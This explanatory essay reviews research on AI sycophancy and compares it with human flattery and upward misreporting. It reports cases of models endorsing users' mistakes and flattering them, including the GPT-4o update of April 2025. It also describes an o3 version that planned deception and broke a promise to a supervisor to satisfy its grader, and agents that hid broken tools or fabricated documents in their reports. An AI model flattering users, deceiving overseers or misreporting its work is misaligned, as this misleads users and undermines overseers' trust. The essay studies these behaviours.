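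Which consideration wins seems to depend on the question. Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared persuasive answers that agreed with it to answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the falsehood, but for the most difficult misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's supposed beliefs, so vanity is an unlikely explanation for their choices. They also had no internet access, and some of them were probably fooled.

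Shapira and colleagues found a similar split in newer reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so these reward models discouraged it on most prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored better and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers measured the reward gap first and it predicted the direction of the change.

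The average gap can be misleading, however. A reward model that usually favours corrections can still produce a sycophantic assistant if a few agreeing answers get exceptionally high scores, because training under strong optimisation pressure concentrates on the highest-scoring answers.

Sharma and colleagues' training results were mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, including more positive feedback on work the user liked. But when they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been its only source.

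Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, and conjecture that training becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but chat users who click a thumbs-up button are rating answers to their own prompts, and OpenAI had begun training on those ratings shortly before the GPT-4o failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

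OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of its flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT called a user's idea of selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift "absolutely brilliant" and, according to the post's title, recommended investing $30,000. More worryingly, OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also been validating users' doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

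OpenAI published the first of two explanations, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. As a result, the model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

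The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and is much more informative. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and the weight of each signal shapes the result. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI hadn't trained on this data before, since it had been collecting it for a couple of years.

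OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 below an honest one, the thumbs-up signal scores it 0.9 above, and the model agreed 30% of the time before training. If the thumbs-up signal has 20% of the weight, the combined gap is

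(0.8 × −0.3) + (0.2 × 0.9) = −0.06

With a penalty of 0.1, the model ends up agreeing 19% of the time. If the weight rises to 30%, the gap becomes +0.06 and the model agrees 44% of the time. Neither weight looks unreasonable, but the higher one makes the model more sycophantic than it was instead of less. Several small changes, each tested separately, could push a model past the point where training increases sycophancy without any single test showing a problem.

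ChatGPT's memory, its stored notes about a user, may also have contributed. OpenAI said that it sometimes made sycophancy worse, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new model and the company compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new model seemed to like it. That should have been only mildly reassuring, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups ought to do well in a test that counts them, and flattered users have little reason to complain. Some later protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time.

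The only sign of a problem came from the least formal check, in which experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. It reported that users came back more often to a version labelled "HH", and that management approved this version to prioritize engagement even though the team responsible for the model's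 behaviour had warned that it was too sycophantic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*.

In both versions, somebody raised a concern and the company launched anyway. The problem was therefore that the concern had too little effect, not that employees stayed silent. If the Times is right, a specific warning about sycophancy had become a vague remark about tone by the time OpenAI described it in public. That looks a lot like upward filtering, although the company may have been protecting itself, or different testers may have said different things. Either way, the company launched a model that told users what they wanted to hear partly because managers gave more weight to the good news than to the bad.

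After watching the reaction over the weekend, OpenAI had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder, that version also had problems with sycophancy. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had been receiving strange emails since March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person had. So the April update probably made an existing problem obvious rather than creating it.

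The company promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations
- weight long-term user satisfaction more heavily in training, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality

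The second promise matters most because it addresses the decision to release the update. Keeping it also depends on managers being willing to disappoint users who like the product, which no test can guarantee. Giving users more control over the assistant's personality could make sycophancy worse, since those who enjoy flattery might choose more of it.

### Learning from what the user says

Biased ratings can't fully explain sycophancy, because models show some deference before preference training begins. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models in five families, ranging from base models (not yet trained for conversation) to released assistants. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the claim shifted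 the model's answer probabilities.

Every base model shifted towards the claim, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as usually wrong. The released models ranked the sources in nearly the same order. Base models have only learned to predict text, so they presumably picked this up from human writing, where experts' answers are often right. But the models weren't responding only to evidence about the answer, since the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which doesn't say that B is correct, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

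Giving way when challenged, by contrast, comes from later training, though not always from preference training. When the user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", most of the base models that Yao and colleagues could test kept their answer at least 80% of the time. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was worst after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it got worse at every stage.

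The study also shows why a falling rate of changed answers can mislead. A user's claim changes a model's answer only if it outweighs the model's initial preference for that answer. Suppose one model favours the right answer by 1 unit of log-odds and another by 3, and a user's claim shifts both by 2 towards a wrong answer. Only the first model changes its answer, although the claim influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues found that later training made models hold their answers much more firmly, so they could look more resistant to users without giving users' claims any less weight. This firmness also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

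Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, go further and argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly a useful behavior, revising an answer in light of new information. They gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a question with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often when the source was described as more accurate. When the user and a trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually chose the source's. This is hard to explain if the models were mainly trying to please the user. The argument also fits Atwell and colleagues' finding that most of GPT-4o mini's shift appeared even when a third party held the opinion.

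They then asked the models the questions under two conditions, telling them either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same influence in both. By contrast, participants in Bond and Anderson's experiment stopped hesitating over bad results when they thought they were hidden from the test-taker. The models' behavior is fairly strong evidence against a deliberate attempt to please, but weaker evidence against the preference-training explanation, because a habit of agreeing could persist whether or not the user is watching. Both instructions also told the model that only correctness would affect its score, which may have reduced any effort to please in both conditions.

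Useful and harmful deference seem hard to separate inside a model. The researchers chose 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models and disabled them to reduce sycophancy, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only reliable sources and no user opinions, they found about a third of the same weights. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted a credible source's position only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and in half of these tests the source offered a correct answer to a model that had started out wrong. An assistant that ignores the manager's mistaken confidence about March may also ignore the manager's news that the supplier has hired more drivers.

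Uncertainty explains some of the remaining agreement. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times each. They counted a model as certain if it gave the same answer every time. In a separate exchange, they let the model answer, then asked it to choose between that answer and a new wrong option.

| Subject | Switched when certain, average of seven models | Switched when uncertain, average of seven models | GPT-5.4 when certain | GPT-5.4 when uncertain |
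|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Guo and colleagues compare this to a distinction that the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard drew in 1955 between conforming because you think others know better and conforming to keep the peace. A subordinate who isn't sure about the supplier may reasonably trust the manager, but one who knows the deliveries are late can't give that reason for agreeing. On this view, an assistant that switches its answer while uncertain is doing something that resembles honest deference, and switching is "pure sycophancy" only when the assistant was certain.

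The second label is stronger than the evidence supports. In the main test, the user asked the model to consider another option without claiming to believe it, so there was no opinion to flatter. A model can also give the same answer 100 times and still treat the new option as a hint that its answer was wrong. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the switching came from preference training, because they tested no base models. Their results are more convincing as evidence that uncertainty matters than as a measurement of sycophancy.

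None of this explains flattery. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that the weights behind factual agreement also cause inflated praise or siding with users in personal conflicts. In Li and colleagues' study, models judged the behaviour in a story more gently when the user had written the story, though authorship is hardly evidence that the behaviour was acceptable. Biased feedback remains the better explanation for praise and validation, whereas agreement on facts probably has several causes.

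### Does the assistant have anything to gain?

The everyday meaning of "sycophancy" includes personal gain, and Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that this assumes a human motive. A subordinate who agrees with a manager may want a promotion. When an assistant agrees with a user, the developer most obviously benefits, if the user comes back. With GPT-4o, the people with careers and revenue at stake worked at OpenAI.

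Whether the assistant has its own motive matters because motives and habits respond differently when rewards end. An employee who flatters for career reasons should stop when the boss loses control over her pay, while a habit left by training should continue after the training rewards have ended. ChatGPT's compliments to the man with the excrement business look more like habit, because training had already finished and the model received no reward for them.

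But the same behaviour could come from a model that is still trying to earn approval. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) describes an assistant as an agent that chooses between honest and sycophantic answers, is rewarded whenever a rater prefers its answer, and has a belief about how much raters value agreement. Such an agent predictably becomes sycophantic if the feedback is biased and the agent is wrong about what people prefer. To distinguish this from a habit, researchers would need to change what the model believes about its rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too.

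*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They wrote thousands of fake memos, articles and transcripts describing what the automated grader rewards and what somebody else wants, then trained one copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If the model follows the grader, each copy should behave the way its documents say the grader rewards.

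Most of the preferences were trivial, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tasks, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

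In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, then could complete its task only by breaking that promise. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, the latest version broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents swapped those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. In one transcript that the researchers selected, the latest version recalled that leadership treated broken commitments as failures, worked out that keeping the promise would make the grader's tests fail, and planned the deception before making the promise.

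A model trained to satisfy a grader resembles an employee who works out what the annual appraisal rewards and does that, whatever the customer or the company says it wants. The grader is like the appraisal, and the user is like the customer, not the boss. If the grader has learned from users' ratings, the model will tend to please users, but if the grader only checks whether software passes its tests, the model may deceive users. A manager can't tell from an assistant's agreeableness which of these incentives it was trained on.

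The parallel with career interest is still incomplete. An employee wants a promotion for the money or status it brings. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking by whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. Their definition deliberately covers both a model that pursues reward for its own sake and one that pursues it to protect another goal, and it doesn't require the model to benefit in any way an employee would recognize.

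Their evidence also comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and they tested a different version of o3 from the one the public used. They warn that a model may rely on simple habits of satisfying users in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. If so, the assistant that praises the warehouse plan is probably acting out of habit, while an agent that can't open the delivery records but still reports a finished estimate may be closer to the ambitious employee.

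## Do AI assistants flatter and agree more than people do?

AI assistants side with users far more often than strangers on the internet do. Whether they do so more often than subordinates talking to a boss is unknown, because nobody appears to have given both the same questions. An assistant that habitually endorses a manager's warehouse plan may therefore be no worse than the people the manager could have asked instead.

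### Assistants compared with strangers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the best direct comparison, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in the journal *Science*. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, mostly on Reddit, and gave the same requests to 11 models. GPT-4o then sorted the answers by whether they explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed, explicitly objected to it, or did neither. The endorsement rate leaves out the last group:

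endorsement rate = endorsements / (endorsements + objections)

The human answers had an endorsement rate of 39%. The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans, a figure that O'Brien (2026) repeated for the Associated Press in *AI is so sycophantic there's a Reddit channel called 'AITA'*. Counts in an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), show that the 49% is a difference in percentage points. The models' rates there ranged from 77% (Mistral 7B) to 94% (DeepSeek-V3) and averaged 87%, about 2.2 times the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have given a rate of only about 58%.

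(The gap on these advice questions was 48 points. The *Science* paper's main text doesn't explain the 49, but it may be the average of this gap and the results on two other sets of prompts, 51% and 47%.)

The endorsement rate leaves out about 70% of the answers. Including them, using the counts in the earlier version, changes the result.

| Who answered | Explicitly endorsed | Explicitly objected | Did neither | Endorsement rate |
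|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18% | 5% | 77% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 2% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 4% | 57% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 11% | 3% | 86% | 77% |
| Average of 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

The average model endorsed users' actions twice as often as people did and objected about a sixth as often. Mistral 7B endorsed slightly less often than people and still has a rate of 77%, because it hardly ever objected. A large part of the gap is therefore missing criticism, which resembles withheld bad news as much as it resembles flattery. The "neither" column is less reliable than the others because it includes answers that endorse an action implicitly, and trained annotators often disagreed about which answers those were.

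The human answers came mostly from the top-voted Reddit comment on each question, with a few from newspaper advice columnists. These strangers risk nothing by being blunt, and other readers may reward them for it. If Cheng and colleagues had used subordinates' answers to their bosses as the baseline, the gap might have been much smaller or even reversed.

The second set of prompts were 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum about personal conflicts that Li and colleagues used, all from people whom readers had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, the rates ran from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks are expected to take their rubbish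 home, but GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The human rate on these posts is 0% only because the researchers chose posts that the top comment had condemned. Another honest reader would surely have sided with some of the posters, so not all of the 51-point gap can be sycophancy. However, Cheng and colleagues found that their results held up when they used judgments from paid online workers instead. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each model with itself. Their comparison is therefore better evidence that models go easy on users, but it doesn't show whether people are less lenient.

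The third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. Most answers again took no clear side, so the average endorsement rate of 47% doesn't mean that models approved of nearly half the acts. Cheng and colleagues' counts imply that the average model explicitly endorsed about 10% of the statements and that GPT-5 endorsed 4%. Each statement was a single sentence from a longer post, so the model had little context for judging it. There were no human answers to compare with.

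All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may have changed since then.

### Agreement with false claims

Most requests for personal advice have no correct answer. When a question has one, researchers can test for opinion conformity in two ways. They can add a mistaken belief to the question and see whether the model's answer changes, or they can let the model answer correctly and then have the user push back. The flip rate is the share of answers that change after pushback.

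In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the first method. They asked Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese web searches, with and without a sentence such as "I believe the answer is No". When the user's belief was wrong, the share of correct answers fell by at most 5.2 percentage points.

Individual answers changed much more than overall accuracy did. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Overall accuracy fell so little that many wrong or uncertain answers must also have become correct. A false belief is unlikely to have helped the model find the right answer, so much of the change was probably instability, meaning that the model would have answered some questions differently the second time anyway.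 Uncertain answers were the easiest to sway. With reasoning switched on, Qwen changed 56.1% of them to the user's wrong answer.

Older flip rates are often much higher. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an overall rate of 58.2% from the 2025 benchmark SycEval and another 2025 study in which models agreed with users' false claims 63.7% of the time. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The first is easy to misread because in about three quarters of SycEval's flips, the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. It went from right to wrong in only about 15% of all cases.

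SycEval also had no control condition to show how often models change their answers without any pushback. Huang and Zhang (2026) provide one in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*. They replay a conversation in which the model has already answered, add a line of pushback, and ask for the answer again. They then repeat the replay without the pushback and leave everything else the same. The effect of the pushback is

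share of answers that change with it − share that change without it

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to one study's hardest arithmetic problems when nobody had objected. An ordinary flip rate would have counted all of these changes as sycophancy.

In Huang and Zhang's main test, 11 commercial models judged 240 short moral stories as "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then either stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently or mildly questioned the answer without giving an opinion.

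| Model | Effect of an opposing opinion (percentage points) | Effect of a mild challenge (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 hardly moved. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also found Opus 5 far less deferential than Sonnet 5, so the difference between those two is probably real. The ranking of the other models depends on what the user says. Across ten of the models, how much a model yielded to opposing opinions was almost uncorrelated with how much it yielded to challenges.

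The choice of questions matters just as much. When Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict on a story 21 times out of 21, an opposing opinion raised the share of changed answers by 17.5 points. On ten stories where its verdicts had been close to evenly split, the increase was 91.7 points. If 90% of a benchmark's questions were of the first kind and 10% of the second, the average effect would be

(0.9 × 17.5) + (0.1 × 91.7) = 24.9 points

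If the two kinds were equally common, it would be 54.6 points. The same model could therefore score more than twice as high for sycophancy on one benchmark as on another.

Changing an answer may also improve it. On the arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded to pushback by redoing the calculation, and an opposing opinion made it 51 points more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new working, and was 16.5 points more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The manager would benefit from questioning Sonnet 4.6's delivery estimate, but could easily talk Haiku 4.5 out of a correct one.

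### Mood, wording and the app

A model's rate of sycophancy also depends on the information it has about the user. Li and colleagues found that every user mood they tested made the models' moral verdicts more lenient, with loneliness having the largest average effect. Even with joy, the share of critical verdicts that disappeared rose by 7.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

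A user's negative mood mostly made models avoid taking a position on unpopular opinions. When GPT-4o had information that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into no stance rose by 63.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient when users mentioned their distress in the conversation than when the same information was in the system prompt. People probably also soften their criticism of someone who is upset, but Li and colleagues didn't measure how much.

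The effect of wording is less predictable. O'Brien quotes Daniel Khashabi, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University: "The more emphatic you are, the more sycophantic the model is." But Huang and Zhang found that the effect of an opposing opinion did not grow steadily with the user's stated confidence, and that insults moved models less than civil challenges. The answer format also matters. When models had to answer yes or no, pressure from the user often pushed them towards "no", whether they were asked if an act was wrong or if it was acceptable. If a test uses only one version of the question, researchers could mistake this shift for agreement or for independence.

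Most people use assistants through an app or website, but researchers usually test them through a programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to the model. The app may add its own instructions, memory and safety filters. Klem and Peters cite a review that found 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through APIs. They sent the same Reddit conflicts through both routes and measured four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's framing, and telling both sides of a conflict that they were in the right.

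| Model | Average rate in the app | Average rate through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the API. DeepSeek was less so, mainly because it told both sides they were in the right in 43.0% of conflicts in the app, compared with 82.3% through the API. This measure is useful because it needs no human baseline. A model that tells both sides they were right contradicts itself, at least when one of them was at fault. The other three behaviours can be ordinary politeness, so the averages probably overstate how sycophantic the models are.

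Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm, but they couldn't test this. If the pattern holds more widely, API tests such as those by Cheng and colleagues may understate how often the public encounters social sycophancy.

Overt praise of the user may follow a different pattern. Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit of OpenAI's models that scored such praise in 20-turn conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in ChatGPT and 1.98 through the API, while GPT-5 averaged about 0.8 in both. Overt praise therefore seems to have fallen from one model to the next, at least in the 14 high-risk and exploratory scenarios the audit covered. The audit had no human score for comparison.

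### How often people conform and flatter

The psychologist Solomon Asch made the best-known measurements of human conformity in the 1950s. He asked 123 male students which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had answered aloud. In each student's session, the actors all gave the same wrong answer on 12 trials. The students agreed with them on about 37% of these trials, although about a quarter of the students never did. People who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1% of the time, so almost all of the students' wrong answers were due to conformity.

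However, a user who disagrees with an assistant is only one person. When Asch used a single actor, participants still answered correctly on nearly all trials. The closest equivalent for an assistant is Sonnet 5's 17.5-point shift on stories it had always judged the same way. This suggests that some current models give way to one person more easily than people do, and that Opus 5 may not. But the comparison is loose, because a moral verdict is more debatable than the length of a line.

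Asch's actors also had no power over the participants. In 1963, Edward Jones and two colleagues added a difference in rank by having naval cadets exchange opinions with a partner who was senior or junior to them. Some cadets were told to get along with their partner and others to be accurate. Over one session, the juniors generally moved their stated opinions further towards their partner's than the seniors did. This setup is much closer than Asch's to a subordinate talking to a boss. But the study measured how far opinions moved on average on a rating scale, which can't be converted into a share of conversations.

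Workplace surveys don't provide that share either. In a questionnaire that Kamalesh Kumar and Michael Beyerlein published in 1991, employees rate how often they use 24 ingratiating tactics on their supervisor, from "never" to "almost always". Someone who picks the middle of the scale might compliment their supervisor every day or once a month. Employees may also not notice their own flattery or not want to admit it. The laboratory and workplace studies that Gordon and Higgins's team analysed mostly show how well flattery works, not how often it happens.

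The figures therefore support a much better comparison with strangers than with subordinates. Models from 2025 endorsed users' actions more than anonymous advisers did, and the gap is so large that moral disagreement probably doesn't explain all of it. Current models differ so much in how much they conform to users' opinions that some probably agree more than people do and others less. There is no baseline for praise, even from strangers.

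### Who gets flattered

Even a reliable rate for subordinates would not settle the question, because employees choose whom to flatter. Suppose that an employee has 50 conversations a week, five of them with her boss. She agrees too readily in half of her conversations with the boss and in a tenth of the others. Her overall rate is

[(5 × 0.5) + (45 × 0.1)] / 50 = 14%

Now suppose that an assistant agrees too readily in 30% of its conversations, whoever the user is. Its overall rate is about twice the employee's, and her colleagues would get a more honest opinion from her than from the assistant. But the boss would get a more honest opinion from the assistant, because the employee agrees too readily with the boss 50% of the time.

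The number of conversations matters too. If the boss also asks the assistant 40 questions a week, the assistant will agree too readily 12 times and the employee only two or three times. Most of the undeserved agreement the boss receives would then come from the assistant, even though its rate is lower. These numbers are invented, but they show why a rate per conversation isn't enough to estimate a person's total exposure, which also depends on how many people flatter the boss and how often the boss consults each of them.

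A user doesn't need power over an AI assistant to receive its agreement. At work, flattery goes mainly to people who control pay and promotion, so a warehouse clerk may get very little of it, but an assistant can give the clerk much the same praise and agreement as it gives the manager. Assistants don't treat all users identically, though. The models that Yao and colleagues tested gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from a stranger with a poor record, and Klem and Peters cite research in which the rate of sycophancy varied with the user's apparent demographic group.

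## Do AI agents hide failures as often as employees do?

AI agents often report work as finished when it isn't, and software project managers often make their reports too optimistic. The closest available figures for the two are similar. In a random sample of real coding sessions, 37% of agents' reports contained a false or unsupported claim about the work. An estimate for risky software projects implies that managers make about 40% of their reports more optimistic than they believe the facts justify. But the 40% figure rests partly on a simulation, and nobody appears to have given people and agents the same job and counted how often each hid a failure.

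### What employees keep quiet about

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees, 34 of whom had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern. But about half of the 40 said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another 23% said firmly that they weren't, and the rest said they could speak up only to certain people or about certain subjects.

The employees had most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), problems with how the organization worked (35%) and pay (27.5%). One in five had withheld a concern about ethics or fairness. The most common fear was being labelled a troublemaker or complainer (30%), followed by damaged relationships (27.5%) and retaliation (22.5%). A quarter thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

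The sample was small and relatively young, and it came from part-time management classes at one university. The interviewees relied on memory. Milliken and colleagues argue that they probably under-reported their silence because they wanted to look good. Recruitment may have had the opposite effect, because the students knew the subject in advance and those with a story to tell may have been keener to volunteer.

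A bigger problem for a comparison with agents is that we can infer almost nothing about frequency from "at least once." The 34 could include both people who withhold one concern in ten and people who withhold one in a thousand. The chance of having withheld at least one is 85% after 18 concerns at the first rate and 86% after 2,000 at the second.

The interviews also dealt mainly with a different kind of bad news from that in an agent's final report, which is about its own work. The researchers asked about issues that worried people at work, and none of the eight main categories of answer was the interviewee's own mistakes. Of the 34 interviewees who had felt unable to speak, 26 suggested that colleagues knew about the issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. An agent working alone has no colleagues who might eventually raise a problem, although it usually leaves a log.

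Larger surveys tend to ask about workplace atmosphere. Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence* reports a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. That suggests many workplaces discourage candour, but a supervisor at one of them may still report every problem.

### Software projects that look fine on paper

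Project status reports are a better match for agents' reports, because the person writing them is responsible for the work. A project manager tells an executive whether the project is on schedule and within budget, and the executive often has no other easy way to find out.

*A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) separates two reasons why such a report might be wrong. The manager may misjudge the state of the project, which the paper calls error, or may describe it as better than it seems to them, which it calls bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers fail to notice the trouble in 20% of troubled projects. They notice it in the other 80%, but report 40% of those as fine anyway. The share of troubled projects that the executive hears are fine is

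0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4) = 52%

Only 32 of those 52 percentage points involve any dishonesty, and the executive can't tell from the reports which ones they are.

According to the best-known estimate of bias, by Snow, Keil and Wallace, managers slant 60% of status reports on high-risk IT projects and are twice as likely to make things look better as to make them look worse (summarized in Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014, *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting*). That works out to 40% of reports being too rosy and 20% too gloomy. The gloomy reports show that pleasing the boss isn't the only reason to distort a report. Perhaps some managers want to leave room for a pleasant surprise.

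The 60% figure is less reliable than it sounds. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article for executives by the same team (reprinted by Capacity Building & Development, 2014), describes it as a finding from the records of 56 experienced project managers. In their academic paper, Keil and colleagues write that it came from a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and that the exact frequency of misreporting is unknown.

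There is better evidence about when people misreport. According to the article, employees were less likely to report a potential problem if they thought they were responsible for it, and if they thought there was still time to fix it. The recipient's power matters too. One interviewee said that telling an executive vice president to end a project he had championed for years would be "career suicide". But in case studies of failed projects, some participants had told powerful decision makers about the trouble, and the decision makers carried on regardless, so an executive's surprise when a project fails doesn't prove that anyone hid the trouble.

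### When an agent can't do the job

The first large test of agents borrowed its idea directly from research on organizations. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, compare the user to a superior who gives an instruction and sees only the final report. They define agentic upward deception with a function that looks at the user's goal and at some evidence, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Deception occurs when

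success according to the final report > success according to the record of actions

The definition doesn't depend on what the agent believed or wanted.

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks that the agent could not complete as instructed. In the simplest type, the agent had to answer a question from an attached file, but its tool for reading files didn't work. In others, the file was irrelevant, or the agent couldn't open it but could open one with a similar name in the same folder. In the last two, the agent had to get a document from the internet, but it had no way to download the document or the document didn't exist.

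The researchers tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. With the broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 failed to disclose the problem in 27.5% of tasks and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%, with the other models in between. When the folder contained a similar file, GLM-4.5 used it without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves, saved it under the requested name and answered questions about it. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the content was invented, which is a fairly lenient standard.

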